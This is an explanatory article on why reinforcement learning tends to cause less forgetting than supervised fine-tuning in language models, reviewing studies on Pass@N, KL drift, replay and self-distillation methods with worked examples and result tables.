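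Cheng and colleagues propose a simplified theory in which a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Training on one problem changes the probability of each strategy there, and part of the change carries over to similar prompts. For a strategy z and a new prompt x′,

π(z | x′) ∝ start(z | x′) · Π [ π(z | xᵢ) / start(z | xᵢ) ]^cᵢ

The product runs over the training problems xᵢ, and cᵢ measures how much the model's internal representations of the new prompt and xᵢ overlap. If training doubles a strategy's probability on one problem, its weight on the new prompt doubles when c is 1, rises by 41 percent when c is 0.5 and stays the same when c is 0.

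As in the earlier three-answer example, RL strengthens every strategy that works, while SFT strengthens only the demonstrated ones. Suppose a model can answer a question directly, use algebra or search through all the cases. On the training problems, algebra and search both work and direct answers fail, but every demonstration uses search. For a new prompt similar to all of them, the theory predicts these probabilities at the end of training, with a very weak KL penalty during RL:

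| Strategy | Start | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Algebra | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Search | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |

If the new prompt requires algebra, RL doubles the model's chance of choosing algebra, while SFT reduces that chance to zero. If the prompt requires search, SFT does better than RL. If it requires a direct answer, as many everyday questions do, both methods cause forgetting.

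RL can still narrow the range of strategies. By the end of training, the model uses only the strategies that work on the most training problems, with each problem weighted by its similarity to the new prompt. If algebra worked on every training problem and search worked on nine in ten, search would disappear. Without a KL penalty, the model would keep only the working strategies that were most probable at the start of training.

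The theory could also explain why SFT hurt Gemma more than Qwen. The demonstrations came from a Qwen model, so they probably used strategies closer to those Qwen already tended to use. But another possible reason is that Gemma had been through instruction training and had more ability to lose. The theory is hard to test because Cheng and colleagues didn't measure the overlaps between prompts in real models. Without those measurements, it can explain a gain or a loss after the fact but can't predict which will happen.

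### New ability or better odds

A model that solves more problems after RL may have gained a new ability, or it may only have become more likely to use one it already had. Researchers try to distinguish these two cases with Pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its probability of solving that problem at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

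Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5 percent of attempts. Its Pass@1 is 5 percent and its Pass@256 is nearly 100 percent. If RL raises the success rate on the first problem to 90 percent and lowers it on the second to zero, Pass@1 rises to 45 percent but Pass@256 drops to 50 percent.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that RL models did better than their starting models with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in maths, programming and problems with images. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Over one full training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (Pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts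 (Pass@256) steadily fell.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce. On AIME 2024, the starting model could solve nearly every problem that the RL model could. It also assigned high probability to the RL model's responses, though that check covered only two problems. A model trained on responses from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, did better than its own starting model however many attempts each was given. They therefore argue that demonstrations can add reasoning patterns that RL doesn't.

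Lucky guesses could inflate the starting model's score, so the researchers read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 such problems from a school maths set, at least one response had sound reasoning. Sampling more randomly from the RL model didn't close its gap with the starting model, so reduced randomness explained only part of its disadvantage. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left Pass@1 about the same and made Pass@128 much lower.

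Liu, Diao and colleagues took the opposite view in *ProRL* (2025), whose recipe for long RL runs includes resets of the reference model. Cheng and colleagues report that ProRL found wider coverage after prolonged training, mainly on tasks where the starting model had rarely succeeded. Their own experiments produced both outcomes. These are the results for Qwen after RL on maths, in percent:

| Test | Pass@1: start | RL | Pass@1024: start | RL |
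|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7 | 46.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |

The clearest gain was on BoxNet, a task from the Reasoning Gym collection. When Cheng and colleagues added programming problems to the RL data, the model's Pass@1024 on BoxNet reached 67 percent.

The other three rows are weak evidence for either side. Each AIME has 30 problems, so the changes are two problems lost in one year and two gained in the other. Three of those four changes each depended on one to three correct responses out of 1,024. GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, so sixteen random guesses would include the right answer 99 percent of the time, and a high score at 1,024 attempts is almost no evidence of ability.

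Programming is a better test because a program is very unlikely to pass by luck. After RL on maths and programming, Qwen's Pass@1 on 377 contest problems rose from 19.7 to 31.6 percent. The RL model never solved 22 problems that the starting model had solved at least once, but it did solve 12 that the starting model never had. One of the 22 was to sum the differences between all pairs in a long list. The starting model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, while every program from the RL model was too slow. The RL model solved one of the 12, a problem about switching on lamps, 74 times.

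Even the lamp problem doesn't prove that RL created an ability, because a model that fails 1,024 times could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3 percent, which RL may have raised to 7 percent. But raising a success rate can amount to a new ability in practice. Suppose a solution needs three ideas, and the model has each one only 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. It will find the solution once in a million attempts. If RL on easier problems rewards each idea separately and raises each to 50 percent, the model will find the full solution one time in eight, although training never rewarded that solution directly.

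## Why training on a model's own outputs causes less forgetting

In the maths experiments, SFT usually damaged other abilities more than RL did, but the methods differed in whose responses they used and whether they used wrong ones. Two studies from 2025 investigated which difference protects old abilities. Both attribute the protection to on-policy data, but they differ on whether low drift explains it.

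### Forgetting at equal accuracy

A model can forget less simply because it has learned less, so a fair comparison has to hold accuracy on the new task constant. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with each method under different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning and forgetting. They started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and taught it maths, chemistry or the use of software tools. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the SFT solutions for maths and GPT-4o wrote those for chemistry, and the researchers kept only solutions with correct final answers. RL used GRPO without a KL penalty, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers measured forgetting with six tests unrelated to the new tasks, on subjects such as common sense, general knowledge and programming.

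The RL models improved on the new task while their scores on the old tests hardly changed, whereas the SFT models' old scores fell as they improved. In maths, even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp loss on the old tests. In chemistry and tool use, SFT models kept some of their old abilities at first, then lost them quickly as they approached high accuracy on the new task. The methods differed in the same way for a robot-control model that learned to pick up a can and was then tested on opening and closing drawers. SFT on chemistry produced the same trade-off in Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so using a larger model didn't help.

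### Drift as a predictor

To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues needed many complete training runs, which would take too much compute with language models. They instead built a toy version with a small network that had learned to label pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The network only had to get odd and even right, so any even label was correct for a picture of a 6. Many different policies could therefore score 100 percent, just as many responses can answer a prompt correctly.

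One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 and 4 for even digits and 1 and 5 for odd ones. The two datasets led to different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but when the researchers plotted forgetting against KL(start‖tuned) on the digit task, all the SFT and RL runs fell on one curve. A quadratic curve accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The R² was 0.93 for KL(tuned‖start), but only 0.34 to 0.58 for measures of how far the network's weights had moved. In the language models, KL(start‖tuned) had an R² of 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the looser fit to noise in their estimates of drift and accuracy.

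If drift determines forgetting, SFT on labels that require the least drift should forget least. In the toy setting, such labels can be made by taking the starting network's probabilities for each picture, removing the wrong labels and rescaling the rest. SFT on these ideal labels preserved more of the clothing task than RL did. In another run, SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off between learning the new task and preserving the old one. SFT therefore forgets more in this setting only because of the answers usually used for training. Nobody can construct ideal labels this way for essays or proofs, because that would require knowing the starting model's probability for every correct response.

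### On-policy data or negative examples

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, had found the same advantage for RL but explained it differently. Working with Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that accepts images, Lai and colleagues compared SFT and RL on a range of multimodal tasks. They attribute RL's resistance to forgetting to its advantage estimate, the number that measures how much better a response scored than the model's other responses to the same prompt. Wrong answers get a negative advantage, so Shenfeld and colleagues treated the explanation as a claim about negative examples and tested it with four methods:

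| Source of responses | Correct responses only | Correct and wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples responses from the current model and trains only on the correct ones. It behaved like GRPO, while SimPO behaved like SFT. The two on-policy methods, 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, also drifted less for the same accuracy. The source of the responses therefore mattered more than whether they included wrong ones, at least for one model on one task, the chemistry questions.

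The comparison between the two on-policy methods is limited evidence because they make almost the same update on average and differ mainly in noise. In the three-answer example where B and C are correct, the average pushes on A, B and C are −0.25, +0.20 and +0.05 whether or not the software subtracts the mean reward. Pushing the correct answers up also pushes A down, even if training ignores every sampled A. The comparison between SFT and SimPO is better evidence because the wrong answers did add information in that case, but they still didn't prevent forgetting.

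### The theorem on three answers

Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for RL's low drift. They prove that, under certain conditions and with rewards of 1 or 0, policy-gradient training ends at the policy with the smallest KL(tuned‖start) of all policies that are always right. The proof treats training as two repeated steps. The first removes the wrong answers from the model's current distribution, which gives the closest always-correct distribution. The second fits the model to that distribution.

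If a model starts out giving answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and only B and C are correct, discarding A raises B to 0.8 and C to 0.2. The new policy diverges from the starting one by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Any other policy that always answers correctly diverges more. For example, always answering B gives a divergence of 0.92 nats, and always answering C gives 2.30.

Ordinary RL doesn't end at the 4-to-1 mixture, though. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, write out the exact policy-gradient step for a softmax model, which is the rule behind the pushes above. B gets four times the push that C gets, so its lead grows. Following this rule in very small steps, with a separate logit for each answer, gives these results:

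| Accuracy | Ratio of B to C | KL(tuned‖start) | Smallest possible KL(tuned‖start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 4 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 10 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 99% | 30 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 99.9% | 93 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 100% (limit) | all B | 0.92 | 0.69 |

The first step moves the model towards the 4-to-1 mixture, and a model that kept fitting that fixed mixture would reach it. But RL draws new samples after every step from a model that now favours B a little more, so its target mixture keeps shifting towards B. The proof avoids this shift by assuming that each fit is exact or that the errors add up to a finite total, and small gradient steps satisfy neither condition. It also assumes that every available policy gives every answer some probability. An always-correct policy gives wrong answers zero probability, so the result can only hold as a limit. Shenfeld and colleagues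 warn that neural networks don't generally have the mathematical form the proof needs.

The last row of the table agrees with the theory of Cheng and colleagues. In their theory, RL keeps only the most likely valid strategies unless there is a KL penalty, and even a vanishingly small penalty preserves the strategies' original proportions. The RL runs in the forgetting experiments had no KL penalty, so the theorem describes a slightly different kind of training from the one it is meant to explain.

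RL still drifts little in this example. At 99 percent accuracy it is only 0.12 nats above the minimum, whereas SFT on C alone approaches a total drift of 2.30 nats. But SFT on B alone approaches 0.92 nats, the same limit as RL. RL avoids being pulled towards an answer that the model rarely gives, while SFT may or may not be, depending on the demonstrations.

The theorem and the experiments also use opposite directions of KL. The theorem concerns KL(tuned‖start), while the best predictor of forgetting in the experiments was KL(start‖tuned), which becomes infinite if the model stops giving A altogether. With B and C held at 4 to 1, KL(start‖tuned) rises from 1.61 nats at 99 percent accuracy to 2.76 nats at 99.9 percent. Much of it reflects how rarely the tuned model still makes its old mistakes. At a fixed accuracy, both directions are lowest at the 4 to 1 mixture, so the mismatch matters less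 when the models being compared are about equally accurate.

### Gains and losses across models

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues compared the methods on four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, all of which could already follow instructions. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the SFT responses. The table gives the gain on the trained task, then the average drop on the other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

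| Model and training | Instructions (IFEval) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
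| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues used a version of REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm, without an advantage estimate, so their results directly test the explanation from Lai and colleagues. On knowledge and Countdown tasks, models trained with REINFORCE learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot just as little. On instruction following, they learned less and forgot more. The advantage estimate may therefore offer some protection on instruction following, though most of the protection seems to come from on-policy data.

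SFT on Countdown was especially destructive. On AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6 percent to zero, and the Qwen model's fell from 36.5 to 0.4 percent. After RL on the same puzzles, the rates were 42.0 percent for Llama and 34.6 percent for Qwen. The SFT models had probably started to answer ordinary requests as if they were puzzles, since training on 10,000 arithmetic puzzles doesn't make a model lose everything it knows.

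The KL penalty wasn't the main cause of the difference. GRPO had about the same trade-off with β = 0.05 as with no penalty, except when Llama models trained on instruction following. Lowering the learning rate made SFT forget less, but the models then didn't reach the same accuracy on the target task, even after ten passes through the data.

Chen and colleagues also varied how recently the model had generated its training responses. When the starting model wrote all the SFT data in advance, and they kept only the correct responses, forgetting was still severe. The smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on its own answers to knowledge questions, compared with 0.3 after GRPO. The theorem would not lead us to expect this, because the starting model's correct answers are a sample from the closest always-correct distribution. The model probably learned the particular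 wording of that sample, since it trained twice on at most five responses per question rather than on the full distribution.

Two Qwen models forgot little or nothing when they trained on new responses that they generated at the start of each epoch. The tests covered instruction following and knowledge, and training continued until accuracy matched that of ordinary SFT. SFT on responses saved from an RL run came close to RL, with slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting. So a developer can get most of the protection against forgetting without sampling new responses at every step.

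Studies disagree on whether the result extends to models that handle images. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* trained models on jigsaw puzzles, a task absent from existing pretraining data. It found that models learned the puzzles quickly with SFT but forgot catastrophically, while with RL they learned slowly and retained their prior knowledge. In *RL Forgets!*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that most of the evidence comes from outdated benchmarks or from tasks that are too alike. They introduce a new multimodal benchmark, MRCL, and argue that RL is not inherently resistant to forgetting. The experiments of Cheng and colleagues, in which RL on maths weakened tool use and safety in one model, also support this view.

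### When drift and forgetting come apart

Chen and colleagues agree that on-policy data reduce forgetting, but in their experiments KL(start‖tuned) was a much weaker predictor of forgetting. The correlation between the two was 0.52 (R² = 0.27) across 18 trained models (two starting models, three tasks and three methods), with KL estimated on 100 examples each.

Drift correlates more strongly with forgetting within each task than across all tasks pooled, because the tasks produced very different amounts of drift. SFT on Countdown produced KL values in the hundreds, while the other tasks produced values between 3 and 61. Within tasks, the correlation is 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for both knowledge and Countdown, with six models per task. But these correlations mostly reflect the gap between GRPO, which drifted little and forgot little, and the two kinds of SFT. Between SFT on the starting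 model's responses and SFT on the larger Llama's responses, the model that drifted further forgot less in four of six cases.

Some pairs of models had similar drift but very different forgetting. On the knowledge task, the small Qwen model lost 14.0 points with a KL of 3.0 after SFT on its own initial responses, while the small Llama model lost 0.3 points with a KL of 4.1 after GRPO. These results are hard to reconcile with a single curve relating drift to forgetting for all models, though different starting models may tolerate different amounts of drift.

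Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, looked at models that learn new facts from documents. They trained on 5,000 invented news passages or on about 3,200 biomedical texts from a dataset called BioASQ, using several supervised methods. These are the correlations between KL per token on the training documents and forgetting:

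| Model | Documents | Forgetting of instructions | Forgetting of maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Three of the four biomedical correlations are negative, meaning that more drift went with less forgetting. But each correlation is based on only six models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in size to be statistically significant, and none does. The models also forgot less on the biomedical texts, which left little forgetting for drift to predict. For example, Llama's score for following instructions didn't change at all after ordinary SFT. The table gives reason to doubt that more drift always goes with more forgetting, but it is too weak to show that more drift goes with less.

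The same experiments show that forgetting can be hard to prevent. Ordinary SFT on the news passages cut the larger Qwen model's maths score from 49.9 to 24.5 percent. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.1 raised the score only to 27.6 percent, although the same penalty almost eliminated the drop in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Having the model rewrite the passages in its own words before training raised the score to 28.3 percent. A rewritten passage may match the model's style, but it still contains facts the model would not have produced unprompted.

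Padmanabhan and colleagues compared each model with its raw pretrained version on seven tests. The abilities that earlier fine-tuning had improved most were the ones that new training damaged most, with a correlation between 0.83 and 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in the fourth. Instruction following, maths and programming fell, while general knowledge and several kinds of reasoning usually didn't. A single figure for drift on the new documents can't predict this pattern, because it doesn't show which abilities are fragile.

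In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) reports a case where drift matched even more closely but forgetting clearly differed. Nie trained a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters on GSM8K school maths and tested it on truthfulness and general knowledge. Retention is the share of its original score that the model kept, averaged over those two tests.

| Training | Maths accuracy | Drift | Retention |
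|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44.8% | | |
| Mild SFT | 51.2% | 0.0096 | 1.00 |
| Heavy SFT | 42.0% | 0.0109 | 0.83 |
| On-policy distillation from the heavy SFT model | 46.6% | 0.0109 | 0.95 |
| On-policy distillation from the mild SFT model | 51.2% | 0.0147 | 0.98 |
| RL | 47.2% | 0.0110 | 0.99 |

In on-policy distillation, the model being trained starts a response and a teacher writes the continuation it learns from. The heavy SFT model and the model that learned from it drifted by almost the same amount (0.01093 and 0.01092), but the heavy SFT model retained 83 percent of its old scores and its student retained 95 percent. The model that drifted furthest retained 98 percent. The mild SFT model learned more maths than the RL model and forgot nothing, so off-policy data don't always cause forgetting.

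This doesn't directly refute the KL result, because Nie measured drift with the maximum mean discrepancy between simple features of the words in sampled text. Two models could be equally distant by that measure and have very different KL divergences. Each row also comes from a single run on one very small model, and Nie describes the study as evidence for a hypothesis rather than a benchmark result.

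### Whether the target includes the old behaviour

Textbook intuition suggests that SFT should forget less than RL, because SFT spreads probability over its whole target while RL settles on part of it. Chen and colleagues use a simulation to reconcile this with the finding that RL forgets less. In the simulation, two bell curves represent old and new behaviour. When the model was a single bell curve that had to move from old to new, SFT did forget less, losing 0.64 of its overlap with the old curve compared with 0.70 for RL.

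The result reversed when the model had two curves, one already over the old behaviour and one some distance from the new. RL moved the second curve to the new behaviour and left the first almost unchanged. SFT stretched the second curve, drew probability away from the first and lost 0.12 of the overlap with the old behaviour. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is more like the two-curve model because it has many kinds of behaviour. RL also began to cause forgetting when they moved the new behaviour further from the model's second curve.

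In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) worked out the mathematics of the two-curve model. Suppose the model already represents both kinds of behaviour perfectly, the two don't overlap, and the only thing left to learn is w, the share of its responses that show the old behaviour. For SFT on new data alone, the divergence is

KL(new‖model) = −ln(1 − w).

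At w = 0.75 this is 1.39 nats, at w = 0.5 it is 0.69, and it reaches zero only at w = 0. The best SFT model therefore drops the old behaviour completely, even though it could represent both perfectly. For RL, they assume a target in which the old behaviour has a share s, so the divergence is

KL(model‖target) = w · ln(w/s) + (1 − w) · ln((1 − w)/(1 − s)).

This is zero only when w = s. If the target is 75 percent old behaviour, the best RL model keeps it at 75 percent. There is also a proof that RL barely disturbs an old curve already in the right place, as long as the old and new curves are far enough apart.

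The two methods have different targets here, and that difference alone determines how much of the old behaviour remains at the optimum. SFT on data with 75 percent old responses would also end at w = 0.75. RL towards a target without the old behaviour would lose it, and rewards can easily produce such a target. Suppose the model shows the old behaviour 75 percent of the time on some prompt and only the new behaviour earns a reward of 1. With β = 0.05, the value Chen and colleagues used, the old behaviour almost disappears at the optimum. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan find a similar collapse in TTT-Discover, a reward-based method, when its KL penalty is too weak.

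The two-curve model doesn't explain why RL on chemistry questions doesn't damage programming ability. In that model, old and new behaviours compete as responses to the same prompt, but a chemistry run contains no programming requests and so never rewards responses to them. Training can therefore damage programming only by changing the parameters that all prompts share. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain how drift on one task disrupts another. In the toy network, they found only that training steps that caused more drift on digits tended to point more in the direction that increases errors on clothing.

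### How a preference for certain words can spread

Liang and colleagues offer one possible mechanism. Their simplified model chooses between two meanings, each of which it can express in several ways, such as "yes" and "yep" or "no" and "nope". The SFT teacher always gives the correct meaning but uses some wordings more than others. If it always writes "yes" but alternates between "no" and "nope", SFT raises the model's score for "yes" on prompts like those in the training data. Older tasks share some features with those prompts, so the increase carries over to them. If "no" led "yes" by 0.3 on an old prompt, raising the score for "yes" by 0.5 makes the model answer incorrectly, even though every demonstration was correct.

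RL rewards "yes" and "yep" equally when both are right. Liang and colleagues prove that a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer stays that way under exact policy gradients, and that it keeps perfect accuracy on both the old task and the new one. SFT from the same starting point makes errors on both tasks, at least for a limited period of training.

The starting condition matters because real models use some words more than others. If a model says "yes" four times as often as "yep", RL would push "yes" four times as hard, as with B and C, and strengthen that habit. But it would not introduce a teacher's different habit. This fits the evidence that RL usually causes less forgetting but does not eliminate it, although Liang and colleagues tested the mechanism only in simulations of their simplified model.

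### Replay of old data

A more direct way to prevent forgetting is replay, which mixes old data into training on the new task. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that replay has different effects in SFT and RL. In SFT, it changes the target the model is trained to match. If 20 percent of the examples show the old behaviour, the best-fitting model in the two-curve case gives that behaviour a 20 percent share. If old responses are added to the model's output but not to the training data, the learned share still falls to zero, and only the added responses remain.

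When the target in RL already includes the old behaviour, replaying old data leaves the target unchanged but makes the old behaviour more likely to appear in each batch. Suppose the model shows the old behaviour in only 1 percent of its responses. A batch of 64 responses then has a 53 percent chance of containing none of it, and the resulting update can train the model as if the target included only the new behaviour. If each response instead has a 10 percent chance of being drawn from old data, the chance of a batch without the old behaviour falls to less than one in a thousand.

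Replay makes old responses too common in the batch, so the software has to weight each response by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the mixture of new and replayed responses. This makes the update correct on average. Such weights can be very large when the data come from an unrelated source, which makes training erratic, but with 10 percent replay no weight can exceed 1.11.

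## Supervised training on a model's own outputs

Developers often have only a set of demonstrations, without the reward needed for RL or the old data needed for replay. SFT on the demonstrations trains the model on text it didn't write. Alternatively, the model can write its own response, and a teacher can supply a target for each token. The teacher can be a stronger model or the same model with extra information in its prompt.

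### A teacher that has seen the answer

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method of the second kind, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). For each question, the model, acting as the student, writes a response without seeing the demonstration. A second copy, the teacher, gets the question, the demonstration and an instruction to give its own response. It computes a next-token distribution at each position in the student's response, given what the student has written so far, but doesn't write a response itself. Training moves the student's distributions towards the teacher's. The teacher's parameters are a slow running average of the student's.

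The three-answer example shows how the target differs from SFT's. B and C are correct, and the demonstration shows C. The teacher's probabilities in this example are invented.

| Answer | Correct | Student | Teacher | SFT push | SDFT push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| B | yes | 0.4 | 0.45 | −0.4 | +0.05 |
| C | yes | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.9 | +0.4 |

The SDFT push is the teacher's probability minus the student's. SFT lowers B, but SDFT raises it slightly because the teacher still gives B a high probability. The teacher can also keep the model's usual wording, which should avoid many of the confident conflicts found in SFT data.

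These pushes come from KL(teacher‖student) at each token. Shenfeld and colleagues derived the method with KL(student‖teacher), which makes it equivalent to RL where the reward is the logarithm of how many times more probable a response is under the teacher than under the student. In practice KL(teacher‖student) worked best, so the derivation doesn't strictly cover the version they used. KL(teacher‖student) also gives a strong push to tokens the student hardly ever samples, so SDFT can teach them as long as the student's text reaches a place where they fit.

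The method depends on a teacher that is accurate and still close to the student. On a set of tool-use tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right call 42 percent of the time without a demonstration and 100 percent of the time with one. The second result is expected because the demonstration contains the right call, but Shenfeld and colleagues also read 50 of the teacher's responses and found the reasoning valid in all of them. The teacher's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with SFT.

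### Gains and forgetting with SDFT

In the main experiments, the same Qwen model learned undergraduate chemistry, tool use or medical reasoning. SDFT reached higher accuracy than SFT on all three, and it reduced scores on six general tests only slightly, while SFT reduced them substantially. When the model learned the three tasks in sequence, its score on each task dropped under SFT once training moved to the next, but it kept all three skills under SDFT.

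SDFT also taught the model new facts from articles about natural disasters in 2025. The SDFT model answered 89 percent of direct questions with every detail correct, compared with 80 percent for the SFT model. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the SDFT model scored 98 percent and the SFT model 80 percent.

Another test fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think, which reasons at length, with medical demonstrations that contained no reasoning. SFT shortened the model's average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and lowered its accuracy from 31.2 to 23.5 percent. SDFT shortened the average response only to 4,180 tokens and raised accuracy to 43.7 percent.

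Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether the teacher alone explained the gains by training the student on responses the teacher wrote. On tool use, this worked better than SFT on the original demonstrations but worse than SDFT, whether the student learned from the teacher's tokens or from its full distributions. Training on the student's own text therefore also contributed to the gains.

SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It also needs a model that can make good use of an example in its prompt. On chemistry, it scored lower than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points higher with 7 billion parameters and seven points higher with 14 billion. Student models sometimes learned to use phrases such as "Based on the text..." even when they were given no such text. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens mostly fixed this. Teaching a model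 to reason in writing was difficult if it didn't already do so.

### Feedback in place of a demonstration

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, replaced the demonstration with feedback on the student's attempt. In self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), the teacher's prompt may include an error message, a failed test or one of the model's own successful attempts at the same question. In one example, the model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Given the same code and that feedback, the teacher assigns token probabilities that differ from the student's mainly where the code sets the end of the range. GRPO would give every token in the failed attempt the same negative score.

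They trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems and tested it on the same problems, with only half of the tests available during training. For comparison, they ran GRPO, as well as SFT on the teacher's correct responses. Scores are in percent, and the last column averages four measures of instruction following, writing and knowledge.

| Training | Programming | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.9 | 43.5 |
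| SFT on the teacher's responses | 42.7 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 42.4 |

SDPO learned the most and forgot the least. But this was a mild test of forgetting, with training on a single task, and even SFT lost only 2.1 points on the other abilities. SDPO scored 0.6 points higher than GRPO on those abilities.

### Four tasks in sequence

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave SDPO a harder test in *Denser ≠ Better*, training Qwen3-4B-Thinking on maths, then science, then tool use, then programming. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent after each stage of SDPO with a frozen teacher.

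| After training on | AIME: GRPO | AIME: SDPO | Science: GRPO | Science: SDPO | Tool use: GRPO | Tool use: SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (start) | 32.7 | 32.7 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 48.9 | 48.9 |
| Maths | 44.7 | 56.4 | 51.3 | 47.4 | 50.5 | 52.1 |
| Science | 54.9 | 49.3 | 56.4 | 65.7 | 52.1 | 48.5 |
| Tool use | 56.2 | 41.1 | 60.6 | 70.4 | 58.7 | 37.4 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 34.4 | 61.9 | 70.7 | 57.7 | 9.9 |

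The model learned maths faster with SDPO than with GRPO, but then lost nearly all of the gain. The GRPO-trained model finished above the starting model on all ten tests in the study, including tests of logic and general knowledge. SDPO kept its lead over GRPO in science.

Forgetting explains only part of SDPO's failure on tool use. Its score fell by 11 points during the tool-use stage itself, but SDPO raised the score to 55.5 percent when tool use was the only task. The earlier stages seem to have left the model unable to learn from its teacher.

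The settings also favoured GRPO on retention. SDPO used ten times the learning rate and four times as many questions per step. Larger steps could explain some of its extra drift, regardless of the training target. Wang and colleagues took the learning rates from the original SDPO work, where they had caused little forgetting after one task. Comparing the methods at equal accuracy on each new task would be more informative.

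SDPO still did better than SFT when Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on three tasks in sequence. The model's average score started at 51.6 percent and ended at 11.6 percent with SDPO and 71.8 percent with GRPO. With SFT, it ended with a score of zero on every test.

Wang and colleagues also prove that matching a self-teacher generally requires more drift than the task does. The teacher in the three-answer table is right 95 percent of the time and has a KL divergence of 0.74 nats from the student. The closest policy with the same accuracy keeps the 4 to 1 ratio of B to C and diverges by only 0.49 nats. The teacher's preference for C comes only from the demonstration. RL also drifts more than the minimum, but in the earlier example the excess was less than half as large.

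### A moving teacher

A frozen teacher becomes outdated as the student improves, while a teacher that follows the student closely can copy its faults. Hübotter and colleagues saw the second problem in their programming experiment. When the teacher always had the student's current parameters, the score peaked at 36.1 percent and training eventually broke down. A frozen teacher reached 48.8 percent, and a teacher whose parameters moved 1 percent of the way towards the student's at each step reached 49.3 percent.

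Wang and colleagues found that moving the teacher 5 percent of the way toward the student at every step was too fast for maths. It cut the AIME score to 34.4 percent, from 56.4 percent with a frozen teacher. Moving the teacher 40 percent of the way every ten steps, which is about the same total movement, brought the score back to 55.0 percent. Replacing the teacher completely every ten steps gave 57.5 percent. The damage therefore came from updating the teacher at every step, not from using a recent copy of the student.

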